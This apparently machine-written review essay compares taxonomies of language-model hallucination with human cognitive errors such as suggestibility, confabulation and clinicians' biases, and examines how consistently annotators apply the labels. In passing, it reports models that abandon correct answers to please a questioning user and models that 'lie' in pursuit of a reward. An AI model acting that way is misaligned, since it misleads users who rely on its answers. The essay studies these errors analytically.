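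Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, sort hallucinations into six categories based on their likeness to human cognitive errors. They object to the term "hallucination" because models perceive nothing, and they expect psychology to suggest more general remedies than task-specific schemes do. People keep many of these cognitive errors in check through metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, which includes source monitoring. Berberette and colleagues think developers could imitate this without giving models real self-awareness. They cite two existing methods that make a model question its own answers, but don't claim that the inventors drew on psychology.

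The table gives their definitions and examples. All the models in it date from 2023 or earlier.

| Category | In people | In models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source amnesia | A person remembers something but not where it came from | A model can't recall where its information came from | Llama 2 describes detritivores (animals that eat dead matter), then cites a paper that doesn't exist |
| Availability heuristic | Information that comes to mind easily sways a decision | A model draws heavily on whatever its training data repeat | GPT-3 refers to a nurse as "she" and a plastic surgeon as "he", though the prompts don't mention gender |
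| Recency effect | People give more weight to recent information | Human feedback leads a model to please users and favour recent interactions | GPT-4 says in March 2023 that 17077 is prime, which is right, and in June that it isn't |
| Cognitive dissonance | A person feels tension between conflicting beliefs | Conflicts in the training data create a tension that outlasts training | Llama 2 writes that pit bulls are easy to train, then lists training as a difficulty |
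| Suggestibility | Other people's suggestions add false information to a memory | Errors in the user's prompt add false information to a response | Bard solves a problem, then abandons the right answer when the user questions it |
| Confabulation | A person produces false memories without intent to deceive | A model produces confident but misleading output in trying to fulfil the prompt | ChatGPT states that the paper on YOLOv4, an image-recognition system, leaves out a formula that it contains |

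### How well the pairs match

Suggestibility is the best match. In the example, Bard was asked for twice the derivative of $3x^2$ and correctly answered $12x$. When the researchers asked whether the answer was wrong and gave a reason for doubting it, Bard switched to a wrong answer with wrong working. A misleading remark can also make a person abandon a correct answer. But psychologists define suggestibility as a distortion of memory, and a conversation doesn't change a model's weights. Bard would probably have solved the problem correctly in a new conversation, whereas a witness who has absorbed a false suggestion may repeat it to someone else weeks later. Bard behaved more like a student who knows the answer but gives way to the teacher.

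The other pairs fit less well. Berberette and colleagues describe source amnesia as one of Schacter's seven sins, but it isn't on his list. The nearest entry is misattribution, in which a person attributes a memory to the wrong source. A person who had forgotten where they read about detritivores would most likely say so, whereas Llama 2 invented a paper and summarised it. There may also have been no single source to forget, since a short description of a common topic probably draws on many texts. The invented paper is more like Henry's false claim that his four children were adopted, which he made when someone questioned his earlier answer. Clinicians call this confabulation. A second example, in which a model answers a medical question by mixing medical literature with details from fiction, is closer to a failure of source monitoring, but it is hypothetical.

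The availability heuristic misleads people because some things come to mind more easily than their frequency warrants. The proposed counterpart in language models differs because it relies on frequency itself, favoring what the training data repeat most. If most nurses in the data are women, "she" is the most likely pronoun for a nurse. The model may still exaggerate the pattern, since if 90% of the nurses in the data were women and it always chose the most likely token, every nurse in its output would be a woman. That is a good reason to worry about stereotypes, but the nurse doesn't exist, so the example contains no false statement. A better example is the wrong answer that Obama was born in Chicago, which Cheang and colleagues trace to the frequent pairing of the two names.

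In psychology, the recency effect means that people who hear a list tend to remember the last items better. The natural counterpart would be a model that gives too much weight to the end of a long prompt. Berberette and colleagues instead describe a model that learns over time to confirm what its raters already believe, even when the answers are false, because the raters prefer such answers. The raters are the ones with the bias, and the model learns to please people, which is also how the paper explains suggestibility.

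The evidence for the recency effect category is a comparison by Chen and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and reported large drops in its performance on mathematics and programming. A difference between two versions of a product is not a recency effect in the psychological sense. Asking whether 17077 is prime doesn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at recognising primes, because a version that answered "yes" to every such question would have got it right. A fair test would also include numbers that aren't prime. Berberette and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't be sure what caused the change, and they offer the recency effect only as speculation.

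Leon Festinger, who introduced cognitive dissonance in 1957, meant the discomfort that people feel when their beliefs conflict, which often pushes them to give up one of the beliefs. Berberette and colleagues say that they use the term metaphorically, and that models neither hold beliefs nor feel uncomfortable. That leaves only a conflict between documents in the training data. People also tend to get rid of the contradiction, whereas the model leaves it in the answer. It is doubtful that the example contains a contradiction, since many dog owners would agree with both of the claims in it. Llama 2, listing the pros and cons of owning a pit bull, wrote that the dogs are easy to train with positive reinforcement, and also that they can be stubborn and may need patient training.

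The paper describes confabulation as a broad category that can include outputs that don't fit the other five, but also endorses "confabulation" as a better general name for model errors than "hallucination". The word therefore names both the whole set and one part of it. The paper's example is also odd, because confabulating patients fill a gap with invented material, whereas ChatGPT reported a gap where there wasn't one and then advised the user to check the official documentation.

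The leftover cases presumably include the paper's opening example, in which ChatGPT answered the derivative problem with 12. Berberette and colleagues attribute the answer to a misreading of "two times the derivative" as an instruction to differentiate twice. But the second derivative of $3x^2$ is 6, so the misreading alone doesn't produce 12. Most of the six categories require inferring a cause from a single answer, which is hard to do.

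Berberette and colleagues define their terms for models mainly by cause, namely repetition or conflict in the training data, human feedback, and errors in the prompt. Lamba and colleagues list nearly the same causes without using any psychology. The scheme therefore largely classifies hallucinations by cause, using names borrowed from psychology. It has the same practical problem as other such schemes, since nobody can tell from a conversation about pit bulls that conflicting documents produced the answer. Berberette and colleagues also accept that several of their categories overlap.

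*I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (Barros, 2025) proposes four types of hallucination that people and machines share: sensory, confabulatory, factual and contextual. The confabulatory and factual types overlap, since the paper's example of the first is invented references and its example of the second is a non-existent book.

### Confabulation in text and hallucination in speech

De Boer and colleagues make a narrower comparison. They match text models with patients who confabulate, and speech-recognition systems such as OpenAI's Whisper with people who hear voices. Because they pair each kind of system with one symptom, they don't have to sort one model's errors into six kinds.

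| | Confabulating patients | Text models | People who hear voices | Speech recognisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | Gaps in memory, poor executive control, poor source monitoring | Missing or biased training data, ambiguous prompts | Excessive prediction, sensory deprivation, background noise | Background noise, unclear speech, silence |
| Check on truth | None: the patient is sincere | None built in | The person takes an inner experience for an outside voice | The system treats noise as signal |
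| Influences on content | Wording of questions, beliefs, emotions | Wording of prompts, biases in training | Personal worries | Social biases, such as stereotypes |
| Repetition | Not typical | Not typical | Recurring insults, commands and themes | Repeated words |
| Language | Not relevant | Not relevant | Bilingual people hear voices in different languages | Output sometimes appears in the wrong language |

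The speech half of the table is more convincing. Whisper invents more words when nobody is talking or the speaker is hard to understand, and people are also more likely to hear voices when the signal is weak. Each decibel of hearing loss multiplies the odds of auditory hallucinations by 1.02, so a loss of 35 decibels would roughly double them. Both kinds of hallucination tend to be repetitive. The resemblance in content is weaker evidence. In one study, 38% of Whisper's hallucinations contained something harmful, including 19% that involved violence or death, and the voices that people hear are often abusive. De Boer and colleagues give no comparable percentage for human voices, and they attribute Whisper's violent phrases to patterns in its training data, not to any feeling of threat.

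The text half mixes clinical confabulation with errors that healthy people make. To show that context matters in both cases, de Boer and colleagues mention eyewitnesses who "remember" broken glass after someone asks how fast two cars were going when they smashed into each other. They compare this with a chatbot that accepts the premise of the prompt "Explain why vaccines cause autism". Berberette and colleagues would call both suggestibility. De Boer and colleagues also cite the question about Moses and the Ark as an example of confabulation. Four months later, Kim and colleagues used the same question to introduce semantic illusion, which they contrast with confabulation.

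De Boer and colleagues regard a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data as misinformed, not as confabulating. This is sensible, because a person who repeats a mistake from a bad textbook isn't confabulating either. But it means that people can't confidently label an error as confabulation unless they know what the training data contained, and for most models they don't.

### Parallels with doctors' biases

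Model errors can also be compared with human errors of judgement, rather than memory, using research on doctors. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) matches five biases in clinical practice with errors in models.

| Bias | In a doctor | In a model |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Relies too much on first impressions | Relies too much on the start of the prompt |
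| Confirmation bias | Accepts evidence that supports a working diagnosis and neglects the rest | Follows the hypothesis that the user's question implies |
| Availability bias | Favours diagnoses that are memorable or that came up recently | Favours diagnoses and treatments that are common in the training data |
| Overconfidence | Is more certain than the evidence warrants | Expresses more certainty than its accuracy warrants |
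| Premature closure | Settles on one plausible explanation without considering others | Gives one plausible conclusion without considering others |

These pairs are closer than most of those in the six-part scheme, and experimenters can test several of them directly. To test for overconfidence, for example, they need only compare a model's stated certainty with its accuracy. But a single error is poor evidence of a bias, because an observer could explain almost any omission as one. The observer can call it anchoring if the model overlooks something late in a prompt, or a recency effect if it overlooks something early. To show anchoring, an experimenter would have to move the same information to a different place in the prompt and measure the difference.

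Kim, Jeong and colleagues apply one of the parallels too loosely. They compare a summary that misstates a patient's symptoms to a doctor who, through confirmation bias, overlooks symptoms that contradict the diagnosis. In one of their examples of a false symptom, the notes record that the patient denied having edema (swelling caused by trapped fluid), but the model wrote that she denied "leg swelling". Edema can affect any part of the body, so the summary is more specific than the notes. But there was no working diagnosis that could have biased the summary, and the model didn't overlook any contrary evidence.

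The paper classifies medical hallucinations into twelve types in five groups: factual errors, outdated references, spurious correlations, fabricated sources or guidelines, and incomplete reasoning. An invented drug called "Penmerol" is a factual error, and so is a recommendation of amoxicillin for a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy. The scheme doesn't use the five biases. One type is called "bias-induced", but it refers to stereotypes about groups of patients. The categories also overlap. The false claim that a drug is safe in pregnancy is classed as a decision-making hallucination, a type of incomplete reasoning, although it is also a factual error.

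Physicians in the same study marked errors in models' answers about published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each error they chose a type, such as "Contradicted Fact", and a level of risk to the patient. These types were practical because a physician can check in the record whether a patient had an irregular pulse, but can't tell from it whether the model misreported the pulse because of anchoring.

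The study also tested models on a medical hallucination benchmark. Recent general-purpose models made fewer errors even before the researchers asked them to reason step by step, which improved their results moderately, while models specialised for medicine often had a low baseline. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) quotes a later figure from the same project, in which 76.6% of the general models' output was free of hallucinations, compared with 51.3% for the medical models. The 2026 paper suggests that broad training gives a model a factual grounding that narrow training can erode. If so, the models differ from doctors, whose specialist training normally makes them more reliable within their specialty. But the medical models in the 2025 paper included Meditron and Med-Alpaca, both from 2023, and the general ones included the newer o3-mini, so progress between generations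 of models could explain much of the gap.

### What to call the errors

In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) make the best-known argument for replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation". They object that "hallucination" suggests that a model is conscious of something. They think "confabulation" suits a system whose output depends on learned patterns and context, though they admit that the word is less familiar and less evocative.

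Smith and colleagues also compare language models to the brain's left hemisphere and human supervisors to the right. People with right-hemisphere damage often confabulate, which Smith and colleagues attribute to the left hemisphere acting without the right's sense of context. The analogy illustrates supervision but gives no evidence about how models fail. It also doesn't fit all of the clinical research, since Kopelman links spontaneous confabulation to frontal lobe damage. Smith and colleagues also suggest that randomness in a model's output probably accounts for its confabulations. Randomness can't be the whole explanation, because Tan and colleagues found many wrong answers that stayed the same in every sample.

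*Confabulation* (2024) adds that "confabulation" is more considerate of people with mental illness and makes clear that the output isn't a deliberate fabrication. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) replies that "confabulation" is also a mental-health term and recommends "fact fabrication", although supporters of "confabulation" wanted to avoid the word "fabrication". Researchers have not settled on a term. In a survey that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% of respondents preferred "fabrication". According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Venkit and colleagues examined 103 papers and surveyed 171 practitioners. They found that definitions had drifted and that researchers' definitions didn't match the experience of people affected by the errors.

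"Confabulation" now has at least as many meanings as "hallucination". The table applies five of its meanings to two patterns of error. In the first, a model sometimes gives the right answer and sometimes a wrong one, as with the question about the drug Sotorasib. In the second, it confidently gives the same wrong answer no matter how the question is worded.

| Who uses the word | Meaning | Does a varying answer count? | Does a constant wrong answer count? |
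|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | False details that nothing marks as false | Yes | Yes |
| De Boer and colleagues | Plausible invention that fills a gap | Yes | Not if it came from the training data |
| Berberette and colleagues | Confident, misleading output, including what fits no other category | Yes | Yes |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Wrong and arbitrary output | Yes | No |
| Kim and colleagues | No right answer and no expression of doubt on any attempt | No | Yes |

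The last two definitions give opposite results in both columns. Kim and colleagues defend theirs on the grounds that "confabulation" in medicine refers to errors that arise from missing or inaccessible knowledge. That describes many patients, but patients' stories also change from one telling to the next, which Farquhar and colleagues could cite in support of their own definition. Readers therefore need to know which definition a "confabulation rate" is based on to interpret it.

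Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, reject both terms. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for its truth. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only this indifference, from hard bullshit, in which the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about what they are doing. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because the system is designed to produce text that looks like human writing. Whether it is also hard bullshit depends on whether a program can have intentions, for example through its design. They think the word matters because "hallucination" leads the public and policymakers to think that a chatbot is misperceiving the world, when it was not designed to describe the world.

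In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, published in Scientific American, Hicks and colleagues say that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when what it says is true. Pearson made a similar point about the single process behind accurate and inaccurate output. "Bullshitting" may describe that process fairly, but the word covers true and false statements alike, so it can't help sort the false ones into types.

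The claim that models are indifferent to truth is also too strong for chatbots with further training. Developers fine-tune them partly to give accurate answers, and the features that Ferrando and colleagues found can make a model decline questions about unfamiliar names. But a model can recognise a name without having a true answer, and raters can reward a confident falsehood. Current chatbots probably fall somewhere between indifference to truth and a reliable concern for it, and neither "bullshit" nor the rival terms specify where.

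Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that all three metaphors fail, and they ask what anyone would lose by giving them up. They describe three ways a metaphor can go wrong. The two things may be too different, as in "snakes are just big worms". There may be no known way to match their parts, as in "mathematics is poetry". Or the thing used for comparison may be unclear, as in "life is hell", since few people have a precise idea of hell.

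The six psychological categories do not all fit language models equally well. Cognitive dissonance fits poorly because the model behavior given that name lacks both the discomfort and the effort to reduce it. The recency effect also fits poorly, because nothing in the explanation based on human feedback corresponds to a list. Confabulation is hard to apply because clinicians and philosophers still disagree about what it is. Suggestibility fits better, at least as a description of what happens within one conversation.

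### Similar behaviour and different mechanisms

The main objection to psychological classifications is that people and models could make similar mistakes for different reasons. Supporters of the comparison often accept this. De Boer and colleagues say that the similarity is in observable behaviour and that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different, since a language model has no memory of events in its own life and no executive control. Kim, Jeong and colleagues trace doctors' biases to mental shortcuts, emotion and the limits of memory, but trace models' errors to correlations in the training data and limits on causal reasoning.

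This is a serious concession, because the psychological labels were attractive as a way to apply knowledge about the causes and remedies of human error to models. Doctors can use Kopelman's finding that spontaneous confabulation usually subsides within three years, but it gives no reason to expect the same of a chatbot. If the mechanisms differ, researchers need to test each finding about people on models before applying it to them.

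De Boer and colleagues and Barros reply that the two mechanisms are alike at a more general level, because brains and models both make predictions from incomplete information. On this theory of perception, the brain weighs what it expects against what it senses, roughly according to Bayes' rule:

$$P(H\mid D)\propto P(D\mid H)\,P(H)$$

Here *H* is a hypothesis, such as "someone is speaking", and *D* is the sensory evidence. $P(H)$ measures how likely the hypothesis seemed beforehand, and $P(D\mid H)$ how well it predicts the evidence. If the evidence is so poor that $P(D\mid H)$ is the same for every hypothesis, the conclusion depends entirely on prior expectation. Someone who strongly expects a voice may then hear one. Whisper doesn't carry out this calculation, as de Boer and colleagues note, but when a recording is silent or unclear, its output likewise depends more on which phrases were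 common in training.

Prediction from incomplete information is a good explanation of why weak signals cause trouble for both people and speech recognisers, but it is less helpful for sorting errors. It underlies correct answers as well as wrong ones, and it could apply equally to source amnesia, availability and confabulation. A theory that supported these categories would have to explain what goes wrong in each one that does not go wrong in the others.

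Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, respond to a stronger objection, that models have no mental states at all. If that were true, psychological labels for models' errors could only be metaphors. One argument for the objection is that a model with a given ability should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough, so its failures on small variations of a task suggest that it never had the ability.

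Grzankowski and colleagues answer that an ability can be present without showing every time. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", for example, but they receive the word as a few multi-letter tokens, so the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also fail in predictable ways. They sometimes judge a combination of two events to be more probable than one of the events alone, which is impossible, yet psychologists don't conclude that people can't reason about probability. The paper gives two human errors with possible parallels in models: false memory of the "needle" kind and the Moses illusion, which often occurred in early or small models.

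It adds an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the prompt says that the mother died or that the surgeon is a man. Grzankowski and colleagues explain this error in broadly the same way as the Moses illusion, as too quick an association between a question and a learned answer, though they accept that people may be less vulnerable to this riddle.

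The other argument against mental states is based on how models work or how developers train them. On this view, a model only predicts the next token, so talk of knowledge or belief seems unnecessary. The reply is that two explanations can both be true if they describe different levels. For example, explaining someone's action in terms of neurons doesn't show that the person had no reason for it. Predicting the token after "2 + 2 =" is also an arithmetic task, so training on prediction doesn't rule out learning arithmetic. Moreover, models produce every output, right or wrong, by predicting the next token, so knowing this doesn't help anyone predict which mistakes they will make.

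Grzankowski and colleagues conclude from this that it can be reasonable to attribute beliefs and knowledge to a model in an undemanding sense, for example as internal states that represent something and influence what the model does. They are much more cautious about consciousness, and they call the parallels with human error suggestive.

Their replies are persuasive against the claim that psychological terms can never apply to models, but the classifications need more support. An error can be compatible with having knowledge and still have a different cause from the human error it resembles. People wrote most of the text that models train on, and it contains their mistakes, so a model could reproduce a human error by imitation, without the process that caused it in people.

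How much the objection matters depends on what defines the category. Psychologists identify the recency effect by a pattern in what people recall, and an experimenter can look for the same pattern in a model without knowing what produces it. Cognitive dissonance is harder to apply to a model because its usual definition includes a feeling. Grzankowski and colleagues raise a similar problem about belief. People often feel bad when they encounter evidence against what they believe, and philosophers disagree about whether that discomfort is part of having a belief or merely accompanies it in humans. Anyone who applies "dissonance" to a model has to decide which features of the human case are essential. Berberette and colleagues drop the discomfort without explaining why the rest should still be called dissonance.

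Evidence for a shared mechanism would require matched experiments, in which the same change makes the error more or less common in both people and models. The "needle" error is a good candidate for such experiments because its usual explanation, that hearing a word activates related words in memory, is specific enough to test. If something similar happens in a model, the lists that mislead people most often should also mislead the model most often.

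## Can the categories be told apart in practice?

Matched experiments on people and models, and comparisons of error rates between papers, make sense only if different researchers would give the same error the same label. They may not if two labels fit the error equally well, or if annotators who know the definitions still choose differently. There is plenty of evidence that the categories overlap, but rather little on how consistently annotators apply them.

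### One wrong answer under twelve schemes

Suppose someone asks a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, and it answers "KRAS G12D" without hedging. The right answer is G12C, which the same model gives on some other attempts. The prompt contains only the question. The table applies twelve schemes to this answer.

| Basis of the scheme | Scheme | Label | What the annotator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
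| What the output contradicts | The 2022 survey | None, since there is no source document | The prompt |
| What the output contradicts | Zhang and colleagues | Fact-conflicting | The correct target |
| What the output contradicts | Huang and colleagues | Factual contradiction, wrong entity | The correct target |
| What the output contradicts | Bang and colleagues | Extrinsic, if the training data name G12C | The training data or a stand-in |
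| Where the failure arises | Ravichander and colleagues | Probably Type A, and also Type B if the data contain the error | The training data |
| Where the failure arises | Lamba and colleagues | Conflicting data, method of choosing tokens, or both | The training data and the settings |
| Behaviour under a test | Farquhar and colleagues | Confabulation | Several answers to the same prompt |
| Behaviour under a test | Kim and colleagues | Semantic illusion | Several attempts and the correct target |
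| Behaviour under a test | Simhi and colleagues | None, since they leave out questions with mixed results | Six attempts and the correct target |
| Behaviour under a test | Marín | Type III, a factual error that resembles a correct answer | The answer's position among suitable answers |
| Likeness to human error | Berberette and colleagues | Confabulation, for want of a closer fit | A guess at the cause |
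| Likeness to human error | De Boer and colleagues | Confabulation, unless the training data contained the error | The training data |

Most of these labels can apply to the same answer because they describe different things. "Fact-conflicting" describes what the answer contradicts, and "semantic illusion" means that the model corrects it on another attempt. If the model gave G12D every time, Zhang's and Huang's labels would stay the same, but Farquhar's and Kim's would both change. The schemes based on a reference don't distinguish errors the model repeats every time from those it makes only sometimes.

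Other pairs of categories describe the same observation. Farquhar and colleagues call this answer a confabulation because it changes between attempts, and Kim and colleagues call it a semantic illusion for much the same reason. The label can also depend on which attempt came first. If the original prompt produces G12C, Kim and colleagues record no error, even though the next user may get G12D.

The labels researchers most want are among the hardest to assign. Of the 24 authors Kim and colleagues surveyed, 75% said it was important to classify errors by whether they come from the training data or from running the model. Only 8% to 17% chose the type of task or the kind of input, which are easy to identify from the prompt.

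Even the definitions are hard to classify. In their audit of 91 papers, Kim and colleagues put HalluLens under "any factual error", although Bang and colleagues wrote it partly to separate hallucinations from factual errors. HalluLens counts inconsistency with the training data as hallucination, and none of the audit's other categories (confident, unfaithful and inconsistent output) covers that either.

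### The meanings of "confabulation"

The definitions of Farquhar and Kim disagree about Sotorasib, but some answers satisfy both. If a model names a different wrong birthplace each time someone asks about a minor official, its answers are arbitrary, as Farquhar and colleagues require, and never right, as Kim and colleagues require. This case also fits Li and Du's description of confabulation, in which a model answers without enough knowledge, making its answers arbitrary or mutually inconsistent. But missing knowledge and inconsistent answers don't always occur together. A model that sometimes gives the right target for Sotorasib may well have stored it, and a model with no information about an official can make the same guess every time.

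Kim and colleagues' definition also covers errors that have little to do with missing knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues exclude systematic failures of reasoning from confabulation, as well as cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. If such an error persists through every rewording, Kim and colleagues' test classifies it as a confabulation. This differs greatly from the medical meaning, in which the patient has no intent to deceive.

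Marín counts an answer as a confabulation only if it lies outside the region of answers that suit the topic. "Sydney" is therefore not a confabulation in response to the question about Australia's capital, even if the model gives it under every rewording, but Kim and colleagues would classify it as one.

Marín also uses "confabulation" in a second sense. He calls all 212 of his test answers human confabulations because a person wrote them from memory without knowing the facts. In one type of example, about a Roth IRA (an American retirement account), the answer contains two invented rules, a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and compulsory payouts from the age of 65. All its terms come from financial regulation, so it lies close to the correct answer. Its position makes it look like Type III, although Marín calls it a confabulation because of its origin.

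Berberette and colleagues use confabulation partly as a leftover category, so how many errors count as confabulations depends on their other categories. If someone added a category for arithmetic mistakes, the confabulation rate could fall without any change in the model's answers. *Confabulation* treats hallucination in general as confabulation, so in that paper the word doesn't name a distinct type.

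These differences make results easy to misread. Farquhar and colleagues report a method that detects confabulations, while Kim and colleagues call confabulations a blind spot for existing methods. Both can be right because they use the word for different errors.

Rates are also hard to compare. Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar, in *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, found confabulations in 359 of 608 responses (59%) from Llama 3.1 8B. For the same model and Gemma 3 12B, Kim and colleagues reported 36% or 4%, depending on the instructions. The 59% is a share of all responses, right and wrong, to prompts meant to provoke confabulation, whereas the 36% is a share of wrong answers to short factual questions. Česnik and colleagues also counted any unsupported, fabricated or misleading content presented as fact. Converting one figure into the other would require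 relabelling the responses.

Mixing types may even change which detector looks better. Marín offers this as the reason his measure beat entailment software by 0.243 AUROC on 900 expert-labelled claims but lost by 0.131 on 102 sentences from biographies written by GPT-3. The biography labels treat any incorrect detail as a major inaccuracy, however close it is to the truth.

"Illusion" has the same problem as "confabulation". *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2026) proposes terms for errors in medical scans that software has cleaned up or generated. A realistic lesion that doesn't exist is a hallucination. The removal of a real lesion is an illusion, because the software has misinterpreted something that was there. The addition of a whole organ is a delusion. The first two definitions follow Esquirol's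 distinction between hallucination and illusion quite closely. Kim and colleagues use a different test for a semantic illusion, which is whether another attempt would give the right result.

The meaning of "intrinsic" has also changed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes intrinsic hallucinations as arising from internal inconsistency, but the 2022 survey it cites defines them as contradicting the source. A summary that is internally consistent but contradicts the article is an intrinsic hallucination only under the survey's definition.

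### How far annotators agree

Česnik and colleagues asked three cognitive science students to record whether each of the 608 responses contained a confabulation and, if so, which of eight types it was, with a short justification. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses rather than differences between raters. The ICC was 0.605 for a single rater and 0.821 for the average of three.

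The higher figure is not separate evidence of agreement. It follows from the lower one by a standard formula for averaging *k* raters:

$$ICC_k=\frac{k\,ICC_1}{1+(k-1)\,ICC_1}=\frac{3\times0.605}{1+2\times0.605}\approx0.821$$

Averaging judgements makes labels more dependable, so ten raters who agreed no better than these three would reach 0.94. The right figure is 0.821 for a dataset that combines three people's judgements and 0.605 for a study where one person labels each response.

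Česnik and colleagues do not say whether these figures measure agreement on the presence of a confabulation or on its type. Presence seems more likely, because yes-or-no judgements can be meaningfully averaged, unlike choices among eight named types. If so, an ICC of 0.605 means that two students would agree on roughly 81% of responses, compared with about 52% by chance. That is respectable for a difficult judgement, but they would still disagree on nearly one response in five.

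The eight types are knowledge gap, demand for precision, explicit constraint violation, false presupposition, false memory induction, authority appeal, grounding, and neutral confabulation. Judging by their names, several describe the prompt more than the answer, which should make them easier to recognise, but one prompt can fit several types. For example, a user might write that a Harvard study proved goldfish forget everything within seconds, and ask for the exact number of seconds. This prompt appeals to an authority, presupposes something false and demands precision. Česnik and colleagues found the types more informative than a simple yes or no, but acknowledge that some were hard to separate in borderline cases.

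### Categories built from users' complaints

*My AI is Lying to Me* (Massenon, Gambo and colleagues, 2025) bases its categories on user complaints. The team collected 3 million reviews of 90 mobile apps that use AI and used keyword searches to narrow them to about 20,000. A scoring program then helped select 1,000 for two researchers to read, and they confirmed 350 as reports of hallucination. The two agreed well at this step (Cohen's kappa = 0.78), but they only had to judge whether a review complained about false or senseless output, not whether the output was actually false.

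The table gives the seven categories with an example of each, and the closest label from the schemes that use a reference.

| Category | Example | Share of reports | Closest earlier label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual incorrectness | A travel guide puts the capital of England in Paris | 38% | Fact-conflicting |
| Nonsensical or irrelevant output | A request for a science-fiction plot produces a list of farm animals | 25% | Instruction inconsistency |
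| Fabricated information | A recipe calls for an invented spice, "solar-salt" | 15% | Fabrication |
| Logical inconsistency | An event is on Saturday, then on Tuesday | Part of the remaining 22% | Context-conflicting |
| Persona deviation | A professional assistant switches to slang and emojis | Part of the remaining 22% | None |
| Visual fabrication | An avatar has three hands | Part of the remaining 22% | None for text |
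| Repetitive output | The app types "hello" endlessly | Part of the remaining 22% | None |

Slang and emojis aren't false, so most researchers would not call them hallucination. But they matter to the people using the app, which is a reason to ask users. The categories also come partly from the keyword search, which looked for phrases in groups such as factual incorrectness, nonsense, fabrication and logical inconsistency. All four reappear as categories. Users who described an error in unexpected words were less likely to enter the sample.

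The categories also overlap in the study's own examples. One reviewer asked for a poem and got the word "cat" ten times. Massenon and colleagues classed this as nonsensical output, although they had a category for repetition. Their definition of nonsensical output lists repetitive responses among its examples, which partly explains the overlap. They also classed a picture of a five-legged dog as fabricated information, although they had a category for visual fabrication. They accept that their categories may not be perfectly exclusive.

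App reviews also miss errors that users don't notice. A traveller will probably spot a mistake about the capital of England, but few users would complain about a plausible but wrong drug target, because most people who asked about it wouldn't know the answer.

### Categories built for one field

Specialists can try to make categories less vague by designing them for a single kind of text. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for peer reviews of research papers. It counts a claim in a review as hallucinated if the submitted paper contradicts it or doesn't support it. Opinions about the paper's quality are excluded, which limits the claims annotators have to check against the paper.

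They started with nine broad categories from earlier work and had three language models divide these into narrower ones. "Number", for example, contains "year discrepancy", which contains "citation year substitution". They instructed the models to keep neighbouring categories separate, but when several models compared about 86,800 pairs of categories, they flagged 434 as overlapping. Human experts then decided which to merge. The 86,800 pairs imply about 418 categories at this stage, and the final tree has 265, so the review apparently removed more than a third of them.

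Some overlap remains at the top level. An overgeneralisation is an accurate point applied too broadly, and a hyperbole is an accurate point exaggerated. If a method fails on three of five datasets and the reviewer writes that it "fails everywhere", both labels fit. The definition of "Number", by contrast, covers any number, including years and ages, which settles many borderline cases.

To build the benchmark, Lin and colleagues had a language model insert errors of known types into real reviews. They then asked other models to identify the types and graded them by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. On single sentences, GPT-5.2 scored 0.66 for number errors and 0.15 for hyperbole. Across seven general-purpose models without special training, scores for hyperbole ranged from 0.04 to 0.15.

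Training on the benchmark greatly improved the results. A version of Qwen3-32B trained on these examples scored 0.91 for number errors and 0.87 for hyperbole. It did nearly as well when a different model had inserted the errors, with overall scores on single sentences falling by no more than six points. So the categories correspond to patterns in the text that a model can learn. These scores don't show whether people can tell the categories apart, because the correct label for each error is the category that the inserting model was told to produce.

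The method also hides any gaps in the scheme. Lin and colleagues dropped the earlier list's "Other" category because a model can't insert an error of no particular type, so every error in the benchmark fits a category by construction. Reviews written by people are a better test. In the researchers' check of such reviews, two experts examined 200 passages that a trained detector had flagged and confirmed 11 as hallucinations. The experts worked on separate passages and discussed uncertain ones with a senior colleague, so there is no figure for how often they would have agreed independently.

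Some of the false alarms came from reviewers who had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper itself. The wording was the same as in a genuine reviewer error, so telling the two apart requires knowing whether the exaggeration began in the paper or the review.

Together, these studies give moderate to good support for distinguishing output that contains a hallucination, or a complaint about one, from output that doesn't. They give much less support for distinguishing between types, since none reports how often people agreed on each category. The results from untrained models suggest where disagreement is likely. A changed number or name is visible in a single word, but recognising hyperbole requires comparing the strength of the claim with the strength of the evidence. People may find the same distinctions difficult, but the models' scores alone don't show that they do. The labels of Kim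 and colleagues stay fairly stable across sets of paraphrases, but that measures the consistency of an automated test, not of human judgement.

### Whether the reader is misled

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* objects that the usual categories describe how the text relates to a reference and leave out the reader, a gap that could remain even if annotators agreed perfectly. One reader may notice a cautiously worded extrinsic hallucination and ignore it, while another acts on a confidently worded one, but both errors get the same label.

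The scale is a questionnaire for people who have just used a chatbot. It has ten statements in five pairs, covering factual accuracy, source reliability, logical coherence, deceptiveness, and responsiveness to guidance. Each pair has a favourable statement and an unfavourable one, and the user rates both from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). If *p* is the rating of the favourable statement and *n* that of the unfavourable one, the score for the pair is

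$$s=\frac{p-n}{4}$$

which runs from −1 to 1, with higher scores meaning that the user found the chatbot more reliable.

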